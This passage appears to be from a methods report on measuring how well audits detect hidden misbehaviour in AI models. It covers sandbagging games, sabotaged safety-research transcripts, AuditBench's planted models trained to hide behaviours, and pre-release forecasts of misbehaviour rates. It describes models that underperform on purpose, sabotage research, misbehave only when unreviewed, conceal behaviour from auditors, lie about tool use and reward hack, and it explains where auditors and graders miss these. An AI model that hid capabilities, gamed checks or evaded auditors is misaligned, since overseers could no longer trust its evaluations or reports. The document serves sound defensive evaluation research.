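Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors a much harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* means hiding a capability during a test, which matters because developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. A team at AISI trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The team could easily confirm the planted behaviour by supplying the password, which had to raise a sandbagger's score on at least one task by a statistically significant margin of at least 10 percentage points.

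The team had an incentive to win, so it used the clean models as decoys. One overused double negatives, and another switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. The rules required proof that the decoys were clean, so none could score more than five points below the model it came from on any task in the game. Training had weakened two decoys by about ten points on a set of hacking challenges. The team left out those combinations of decoy and challenge set because nobody could rule out that the decoys were underperforming on purpose. More generally, researchers can't be sure that a clean model has no misbehaviour beyond what they chose to plant.

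The auditors, a separate team of three or four people, first spent 160 person-hours without being able to train the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, but the referee did not tell them their first-round results before they began. To win outright, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every clean model, and support each accusation with evidence that the referee could follow.

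| Model | Truth | Auditors' credence in sandbagging, first phase | With training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors judged one model out of five correctly. They caught Oak but accused all three clean models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which also had planted misbehaviour. With training access they judged two out of five correctly, but this time they cleared Oak. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably overstated their confidence. A rule with a 90% threshold gives auditors a reason to overstate it, so an evaluator who wants honest probabilities should use a scoring rule that rewards them.

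The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test itself. This restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved clean models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Yew, or train any model on the hacking challenges, the only tasks on which Oak sandbagged. Later analysis suggests that doing both would have cleared Yew and caught Oak. Taylor and colleagues rightly give this little weight, because by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging. But it does show that an audit's measured sensitivity depends on the auditors' time budget as well as their method.

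The result also applies only to the level of access the auditors had. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the same work, notes that the promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get. Outside auditors who can only exchange text with the model may do no better than the team did in the first phase.

Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from ten models (five of them from an easier trial game) and one team of auditors. One hit out of two gives one-sided 95% bounds on sensitivity of 3% and 97%, which supports their decision. The false alarms are somewhat more informative. The auditors accused all three decoys in the first phase, which puts the upper bound on specificity at 63%, but only for decoys chosen to look guilty. Real sandbaggers might be easier to catch than these models if they reasoned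 about their plans in writing, or harder if they actively resisted the auditors' methods.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger auditing game, in which auditors examine complete records of research projects instead of models. A human expert, standing in for a misaligned AI, carried out 10 new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The expert's own description of what was wrong served as the reference standard.

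Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes of working time for each, two AI-written audits to consult, and permission to rerun any experiment. They knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged. After each audit they learned whether the record had been sabotaged, but no one received two records of the same experiment.

The auditors did little better than guessing. Their *AUROC*, the usual measure, was 0.59. This is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged record reports a higher suspicion than a randomly chosen audit of an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. When a suspicion of 54% or more counted as an alarm, sensitivity (the share of audits of sabotaged records that raised an alarm) was 51% and the false-alarm rate was 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised sensitivity to 82%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 73%. Honest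 research contains errors and dead ends, which look a lot like sabotage.

Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of alarms would be correct. They also calculate that a clean verdict at the 54% threshold would lower the estimated probability of sabotage only from 10% to about 7%.

The study also scored whether auditors could identify what was wrong precisely enough to fix it. They did so in 17% of the 155 cases in which an auditor faced an act of sabotage. For 16 of the 33 acts, no auditor identified the sabotage even partly. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw, but none of them noticed the other two. A developer who repairs only what an audit found may therefore be left with a result that is still wrong. Comparisons between games need to account for whether auditors were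 scored on detecting a problem or on identifying it, because detection is usually easier.

AI auditors seem to have done somewhat better than human auditors, although they couldn't run experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 0.74 and 26%. The uncertainty is too large to be confident that either model beats people. The 95% interval for the human AUROC alone runs from 0.37 to 0.77, because the 104 audits covered only 22 records of ten experiments, and extra auditors can't make up for a shortage of planted cases. One person did all the sabotage, so the study can't show how other saboteurs would fare.

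Another result suggests that the average detection rate across all planted cases can overstate how often auditors would catch a saboteur who acts only when detection seems unlikely. The saboteur had rated how easy each attack would be to catch, and no human or AI auditor identified any act of sabotage in the two attacks rated hardest. However, two attacks are a very small sample, and auditors were no less suspicious of those records overall.

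### The auditor's setup is part of what the game tests

A detection rate from a game carries over to a real audit only if the auditor works the same way in both. Small changes can matter a great deal with automated auditors. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material to read before it tested coding agents. They ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and material, and compared the judges' scores for behaviour, on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without the extra material.

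The effects were clearest for *reward hacking*, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. When the auditor could draw on a real codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one auditor-target pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs started with scores so low that a fall would have been hard to detect. When the auditor instead received transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

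Most of that rise probably didn't come from the transcripts. Slater and colleagues repeated the test with only the benchmark's abstract, which explains what it measures, and got most of the same increase. With a different description of reward hacking, the transcripts made no difference on the study's main scale. Neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, complying with harmful instructions and giving in to a user who insists on a bad code change.

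The choice of auditor model also affected the scores. With no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 3.9 for reward hacking when Grok 4.5 audited it and 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol did.

None of these targets had planted behaviour, so we can't tell from the study which setup was the most accurate. Scores may have been lower with the codebase because the auditor was less inventive and missed misbehaviour. They may instead have been lower because the task was more realistic and the target behaved better, in which case they could be closer to the truth. The judges were also language models, which agreed moderately with each other, and no human checked their judgements. Models with planted misbehaviour could help to test the first explanation. If an auditor with the codebase finds fewer of the models known to sabotage than one without it, the codebase is making the auditor less sensitive.

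Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on Petri's results. An evaluator can test them on models with planted misbehaviour, choose the setup that works best, and then fix the auditor, judge, prompts, reading material and number of turns. The reported sensitivity should come from a second set of planted models not used to make that choice. Otherwise it will have the same flaw as the 42% reported for the investigator, whose developers had practised on the game used to measure it.

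## How the choice of planted models changes the measured detection rate

An audit can have high sensitivity on one set of planted models and low sensitivity on another, even with the same auditor, tools and scoring rule, because some planted behaviours are easier to find than others. A reported sensitivity therefore means little unless the evaluator describes the models it was measured on.

Medical researchers call the resulting error *spectrum bias*: a test looks better when it is validated on patients with advanced disease. Suppose a scan finds 95% of large tumours and 40% of small ones (the numbers are invented). In a hospital study where nine patients in ten have large tumours, its sensitivity is about 90%. In a screening programme where eight in ten have small tumours, it is 51%. Young volunteers rarely have the harmless lumps that cause false alarms, so a study that uses them as its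 healthy group will also overstate the scan's specificity.

In general, the overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

$$\text{sensitivity} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

Here *s* is the sensitivity within each group of cases and *w* is that group's share of all cases. A hospital can correct the weights by counting its patients in each group, but nobody can do this for unsafe models because the share of them that would resemble each kind of planted model is unknown.

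### Four ways to plant the same behaviour

*AuditBench* shows how much the mix of planted models can affect the detection rate. Each of its 56 models is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

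The researchers planted the behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on transcripts of 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about tests in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The model then behaved that way itself when they told it in a prompt that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers collected prompts that drew confessions, rewrote the replies to remove the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. For half of the models, they used a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. KTO reduced confessions more than training the models only to imitate the rewritten replies.

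An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a grader counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

There were no clean models, as in Anthropic's first auditing game, so these success rates measure how well the agent diagnosed a behaviour, not whether it would have noticed one. The rates can still be compared between groups of planted models, and they vary a lot.

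| Planted models | Number | Success rate of the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents (two groups) | 28 | 86.6% and 82.6% |
| Trained on transcripts (two groups) | 28 | about 31% on average (arithmetic) |
| All | 56 | 58.0% |

The figure of 31% follows from the others if the overall rate is a plain average over four equal groups. The four rates then add up to 232.0, and subtracting 86.6 and 82.6 leaves 62.8 for the two transcript groups, an average of 31.4% each. The overall rate of 58% describes neither kind of model well, and a benchmark with only document-trained models would have given a detection rate of about 85% for the same tool.

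The best way to audit also depends on the group. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs in the easiest group (documents, without KTO) and 22.2% in the hardest (transcripts, with KTO). In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools made the agent do worse than it did with chat alone, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who chose a tool using only document-trained models could easily pick one that doesn't improve the agent's success rate on the others, or even lowers it.

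Planted behaviour may be easier to find in document-trained models partly because the agent can recover their training data. In the best tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts for the agent. One of these tools has the target continue raw text, as its training on documents taught it to do. Another has the target write the user's next message. The agent used this second tool on models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. It had rarely spotted this favouritism through chat, but with the tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one. The models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, like the users in their training data, and the agent followed up the clue. A model that had picked up the same favouritism in ordinary training might not produce such a clue.

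Results on the easier groups may also overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 planted models that were all trained without KTO. On one of these, a document-trained model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

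### Matching the models for how often they misbehave

The gap between AuditBench's groups has at least two possible explanations. Transcript training might hide a behaviour better, or it might produce a weaker behaviour that gives an auditor less to notice. AuditBench confirmed that every planted model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but it did not match the strength of the behaviours across groups.

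In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The cake models gave false baking facts in roughly 30% of replies to relevant prompts, the food models favoured Italian dishes in about 12%, and the military models mentioned submarines in about 75%.

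They used seven training methods. Six of them further trained a finished model on transcripts, documents or pairs of better and worse replies, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The pairs method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which teaches a model to make the preferred reply more likely than the other. The seventh method, which was meant to be more realistic, repeated a stage of the model's original training with quirk-related examples making up less than 2.5% of the data.

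Four interpretability techniques then tried to reveal each quirk from the model's internal activity:

- Activation oracles, described above.
- *Activation steering*, which exaggerates the internal difference between the planted model and the model it came from, then looks for hints of the quirk in what it writes.
- The *logit lens*, which translates internal activity into the words it would predict.
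- The *Jacobian lens*, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer.

Large differences remained after matching. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find varied with the quirk, the technique and the base model. The realistic method produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison, which was the most consistent finding.

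Szablewski and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a clean "student" model learns from the outputs of a planted "teacher". They used a student from a different model family each time. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original planted models but only 16.3% in the students, although the students showed it about as often. For students of teachers trained with DPO, the rate was 5.6%. One explanation they suggest is that the original models learned from text with an unnatural style, which left internal traces, while the students learned from a teacher's ordinary replies.

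Adding unrelated data to a planted model's training did not reliably make its quirk harder to find, contrary to earlier work. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the added data substantially lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Chance variation in training probably didn't cause the differences. When the researchers retrained the cake models on shuffled training data, the scores barely changed. But they did this for only one quirk, which was already hard to find.

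The matching was also imperfect. Most models came within six percentage points of their target rate, but the document-trained OLMo cake models fell slightly further below it. The researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because a language model could sometimes guess the quirk from their ordinary replies. Matched models can still differ in unmeasured ways, such as how blatantly they show a quirk.

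These models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. The strongest results also required comparing a planted model with an earlier version of itself, which an auditor may not have. The study is good evidence that equally frequent behaviours can differ greatly in how easy they are to find, but we can't infer from it how large the difference would be for sabotage by a frontier model.

Matching planted models on how often they misbehave is most useful for working out why a detection rate changes. But it removes variation that matters in practice, since real misbehaviour won't always occur at the same frequency. An evaluator who wants to know what an audit would miss should also test the audit on models that misbehave rarely, and report those results separately.

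### Checking that a planted model is a fair case

A planted model can be a bad test case even if the training seemed to work. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes comparing each planted model with the model it came from. The checks cover the planted behaviour, the model's general ability, and how natural its outputs and internal activity are. ("Model organism" is the usual name for a planted model.)

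| What to check | How Wang and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour appears when it should | Its rate on prompts that contain the trigger |
| It does not appear everywhere | Its rate on the same kind of prompts with the trigger removed |
| The model keeps its knowledge | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
| It can still hold a conversation | Score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality |
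| Its written reasoning looks normal | Whether a grader can tell its maths solutions from the original model's |
| Its internal activity looks normal | Whether the change in activity on unrelated text spells out the planted behaviour |

Wang and colleagues ran the trigger check on the medical models they built, including one meant to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They tested it with pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex. A model that diagnosed arthritis in everyone would pass a test that used only female patients, but it would not have the planted bias.

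When a planted model doesn't show its intended behaviour, an auditor who correctly finds nothing is marked as having missed it. Suppose an evaluator tries to plant a behaviour in 20 models and succeeds in 14. An audit flags 12 of the 14 and none of the other 6. Its measured sensitivity is 60% if all 20 count as positive cases, but 86% if only the 14 do.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* before testing their own auditing method on AuditBench models. They used the benchmark's smaller versions, built on Qwen3-14B. They preregistered a rule for how clearly a planted model had to show its behaviour compared with the original model, and tested only the seven that met it.

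However, a strict screening check keeps the blatant cases and drops the faint ones, as does a rule that accepts only unanimous expert labels. The remaining models, like the hospital patients with large tumours, tend to be easier to detect. Preregistration doesn't solve this problem. A sensible precaution is to report how many models failed the check and to report the audit's results on faint cases separately.

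#### Damage that changes what an audit finds

Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's informal note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests of several public collections of planted models. Many of the models scored about as well on MMLU as before training but had become worse at following instructions, and most had much less consistent preferences than the models they came from.

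The note's most worrying finding for auditing is that some models reveal their training data when nothing in the prompt calls for it. The team collected 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench models built on Qwen, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. Of these completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. Together, these shares suggest that about 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour without any connection to the prompt. An auditor who read a few hundred completions would probably find it, but would learn nothing about how to catch a model that had not been trained on documents about itself.

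Commenters on the note raised some fair objections. One of AuditBench's creators pointed out that they had trained the Qwen models without written reasoning and had used the Llama models for their main results. Training without written reasoning probably explains why the note found that one Qwen model often failed to reason properly, but it doesn't explain the leaks. Another commenter thought that most of the evidence of damage was weak, since a model trained to flatter people or speak poetically should be expected to follow instructions less well, but agreed that the planted behaviours were more conspicuous than is ideal for testing audits.

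A third commenter described an auditing tool that exploits the leaks. It collects many completions from a planted model and picks out those to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. The commenter reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, with nearly perfect results on the document-trained models. The work was unfinished, so the figure is provisional. If it holds up, the tool beats the best one in AuditBench's own tests by 15 percentage points, but it may do so by detecting how the researchers planted the behaviours.

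Damage can also make an audit look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 models from Pando, a collection of models trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some of these models had learned to reply with only "yes" or "no", even when asked to explain a decision, so auditors lost an obvious source of evidence that a normal model would have provided. Retraining the models with DPO restored much of their chat quality. Hidden rules also tended to become easier to find with the logit lens in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

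Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Those with better general knowledge tended to have quirks that were easier to read with the logit lens (correlation 0.76). This is a small sample of closely related models, and a correlation can't show that the damage caused the difference. But together with the leaks, this pattern means an evaluator can't correct for a damaged model by assuming that it always makes an audit look too good.

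Mistakes in training data can have similar effects. AuditBench searched 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unintended model behaviour. In 20.3% of them, the model finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Almost all of these cases involved KTO-trained models. The cause was a bug that made a user's message the text to imitate in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. AuditBench corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all its experiments.

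If they hadn't, anyone who later mixed these models with clean ones could have ended up measuring how well auditors detect the bug. The same search is worth doing on any new set of planted models before use. It helps to have a person or model who doesn't know the planted behaviour read ordinary conversations and list everything that seems odd. Clean models should go through the same check and ideally have the same oddities.

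Wang and colleagues also suggest ways to limit the damage. They recommend DPO over training on demonstrations, and advise against mixing in chat data as a matter of routine. Their main proposal is to blend the planted model's weights with those of the original:

$$W_{\text{blend}} = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

Setting *q* = 1 gives the planted model, and *q* = 0 gives the original. Lower values restore more of the original model's abilities but weaken the planted behaviour, so the evaluator has to check the behaviour again after choosing *q*.

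### Worst-case and realistic planted models

A planted model can be a fair test case without being typical. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes planted models by their purpose. *Worst-case* models are meant to be at least as hard to deal with as any real case, so that a method that works on them should also work in practice. *Natural* models show how misbehaviour could arise from plausible training, as when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. *Constructed* models are built to be the kind of AI that people worry about, such as one that schemes to achieve a goal, even though nobody would train a real product that way. Researchers use constructed models to learn about behaviour, and the post suggests building them in several independent ways to see whether the results agree.

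The difficulty of the planted cases relative to real ones matters most when measuring an audit, because it determines what an evaluator can conclude from the result.

| Planted cases are... | A high detection rate suggests | A low detection rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harder than real ones | The audit would find at least this share of real cases | Little, since real cases may be easier |
| Similar to real ones | The audit would find about this share of real cases | The audit would miss most real cases |
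| Easier than real ones | Only that the audit works on easy cases | The audit would probably miss real cases too |

Researchers have to argue for their choice of row, because nobody has a representative collection of real cases to compare the planted models with. A commenter on the post objected that researchers who use worst-case models merely hope that these are harder to detect than real cases. The reply was that researchers should have good reasons to believe it. Another commenter thought that planted models can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Both commenters' points are reasonable, and the second holds even when an audit finds every planted case.

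Whether a planted model is a worst case depends on the auditing method, so the post's listing of AuditBench as a worst-case collection is only partly convincing. AuditBench's models are hard cases for an auditor who asks direct questions, because they were trained not to confess. The ones trained on documents seem to be easy cases for an auditor who gets a model to reproduce its training data. AuditBench also says that narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose misbehaviour developed more diffusely.

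Kane and colleagues built models that were much harder to detect with prompt-based methods. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, and paired each with a model trained never to misbehave. They then tried ten techniques for exposing hidden behaviour, such as starting the model's reply for it, and collected 100 completions per model with each technique. The techniques drew out the bad behaviour about equally often in both models of a pair, so the results did not show which model was which. The same techniques would appear far more effective if tested on models that flatter every user.

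Their own method, which trains a small fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, did separate the pairs. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form then shows it more broadly than a clean one does. But the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour, or something close to it.

A worst case for an audit is different from a severe case of misbehaviour. Arcadia Alignment defines *severity* as how strongly and reliably a model shows the behaviour, and suggests that severe models are useful for testing safety measures conservatively. This makes sense for a measure meant to remove or contain the behaviour. For an audit, severe models can make the test less conservative, because a model that sabotages every task is much easier to catch than one that does so once a month.

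If an audit finds 70% of realistic planted models, an evaluator can say that it finds about 70% of cases that arise in a similar way, but can't treat 70% as a minimum for all cases. In Arcadia Alignment's account, realism depends on whether plausible training could produce the behaviour and whether the resulting model otherwise acts like something a company might release. The checks in the previous section mostly address the second of these. Szablewski and colleagues addressed the first by putting quirk-related examples into a normal training stage, but they did this only with small models and only at that stage.

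Another option is to test an audit on unwanted behaviour that nobody planted, as Kane and colleagues did with two public models. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Their method distinguished Gemma from two models without this tendency. It also distinguished Qwen's false claims from lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that another team had searched for and not found. Using unplanted behaviour avoids the artefacts of planting, but it is less certain that a behaviour is absent, since a search can miss it. Two models are also far too few to estimate a detection rate. They are more useful for checking whether a method that works on planted models also works on behaviour that wasn't planted.

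### Reporting sensitivity by group

An evaluator should report the audit's sensitivity for each group of planted models, with the number of models in each, and give the overall average only alongside these figures. Useful criteria for grouping include the planting method, whether the model has learned to conceal the behaviour, how often it shows the behaviour, and how narrow the trigger is. As with the case definition, the evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results.

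Readers can then apply their own weights. A reader who thinks a quarter of real cases would resemble AuditBench's document-trained models, and the rest its transcript-trained ones, would expect the best tool to succeed about 45% of the time. A reader who doesn't know the proportions can still expect a rate between about 31% and 85% for any mixture of the two. This range may not apply if real cases are unlike both groups, which is a good reason to include several very different kinds of planted model.

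The lowest detection rate among the groups of planted models is usually the safest one to quote when claiming that an audit is good enough to rely on. A developer who prefers a higher rate should explain why real cases would resemble the easier models. Before quoting a low rate, the evaluator should check that the models in that group show the behaviour, because failed planting can also produce a low rate.

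Estimating sensitivity separately for each group requires more planted models. Each of AuditBench's four groups contains 14. Even if an audit found all 14 in one group, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity for that kind of model would be 81%. Pooling the four groups would not resolve this uncertainty, because they all use the same 14 behaviours in the same base model. An evaluator who can afford more models should generally add new behaviours and new ways of planting them, especially in the groups where the audit does worst.

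## Using deployment traffic as the reference

Deployment traffic consists of real cases, so evaluators don't have to argue that the cases resemble real ones, as they do when they plant misbehaviour. But unlike with planted cases, nobody knows for certain which ones contain unsafe behaviour. Evaluators can still use traffic to test a forecast. They estimate how often a new model will misbehave, release it, and then measure how often it does, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

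### From past conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to six steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any important ones to the list.
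4. Run a grader for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. Freeze the forecast and the graders, then release the model.
6. Run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the per-reply rates of 20 behaviours and compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations. Eleven of the behaviours were types of harmful content or conduct towards the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking.

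The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After making the simulation more realistic, it registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It therefore made the forecasts it reports without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before release. It also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### How accurate the forecasts were

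Across the three releases, the 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

The high correlation is limited evidence for the simulation, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. Anyone who knows which behaviours are common can get a high correlation without simulating anything. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

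A developer is more interested in whether a behaviour is about to become more common. To test this, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covers nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the older prompts 7 times. Three of the older prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older prompts in 7.

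Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a fairer test of the simulation's practical value is to select cases by their predicted change. Based on the paper's rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12. The predicted size was sometimes far off. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80%, but it fell by about 10%.

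The team had also registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes. It scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies and *K* is the number that the grader flagged. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p-value 0.66). The registered analysis had given a lower p-value, 0.20, because someone had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team found the mistake after seeing the results and reported the corrected figure.

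Four behaviours show where the forecasts did well and badly (rates per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the method's best result, because assuming no change would have missed a threefold rise. But the error for fabricated facts slightly outweighs that advantage in the average. Most of the simulation's overall shortfall against assuming no change comes from *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but the measured rate was 21 times the forecast.

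The simulation did better when a behaviour's rate had changed more. Its estimate was closer to the deployment rate than the previous model's rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true change is small. The simulation therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for confirming that little has changed.

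### Errors from the environment and errors from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to users' messages from its own real conversations. Suppose the original forecast is *F*, the rate in the second simulation is *G*, and the rate in real traffic is *R*. Then

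$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{G} \times \frac{G}{R}$$

*F* and *G* use the same model and simulated setting, so *F/G* shows the effect of using old conversations. *G* and *R* use conversations from the same traffic, so *G/R* shows the effect of the setting. If *F* is 10, *G* is 20 and *R* is 40, each cause halves the forecast. The two errors can also cancel, which would make a poor simulation look accurate.

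The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main problem was that its software generated replies differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. This is fairly good news for the method, since a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

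Old conversations could still become a bigger problem. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations might help, but OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. They warn against assuming the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

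Before releasing a new model, a developer can measure the error from the simulated setting by simulating the current model on that model's own traffic. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and reported a median error of 1.5 times in its GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the new model's safety tests. It then compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that any bias common to both would cancel. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old simulation running until the old forecasts have been scored.

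### One grader on both sides

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the forecast and the reference depend on the same grader. Suppose a model deceives users in 20 of every 100,000 replies, in the simulation and in real use alike, and the grader misses 80% of these cases. The forecast is then 4 per 100,000. After release, the grader also finds 4 per 100,000 in real traffic, so the forecast looks perfectly calibrated even though the true rate is five times higher.

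Leaving false alarms aside, the grader's sensitivity *s* cancels:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{measured rate}} = \frac{s \times \text{true rate in simulation}}{s \times \text{true rate in deployment}}$$

The ratio would be the same if *s* were 100% or 1%, so no amount of traffic can reveal it.

False alarms can also make the forecast match the measured rate. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% wrongly flags about 10 per 100,000 clean replies. If the behaviour never occurred, the forecast and the measured rate would both be about 10 per 100,000. Several of the rates that OpenAI tracks are around that level or lower, so even an error rate this small matters.

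OpenAI has reported examples of such mistakes. Its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision than the company would like, so more of its flags are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that removing personal details from conversations may also cause false alarms for this behaviour, perhaps more for one model than another. GPT-5.5's score for hateful content on the challenging prompts also fell because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

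Using the same grader before and after release still made sense for the question Williams and colleagues were asking. With a different grader after release, they couldn't have told whether a mismatch came from the simulation or from the change of grader. They also state that their rates come from imperfect measuring procedures. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, so there is no reason to think they actually miss 80% of cases. But evidence of the graders' accuracy has to come from that validation, because agreement between forecast and traffic adds nothing to it.

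#### When a new model is harder to grade

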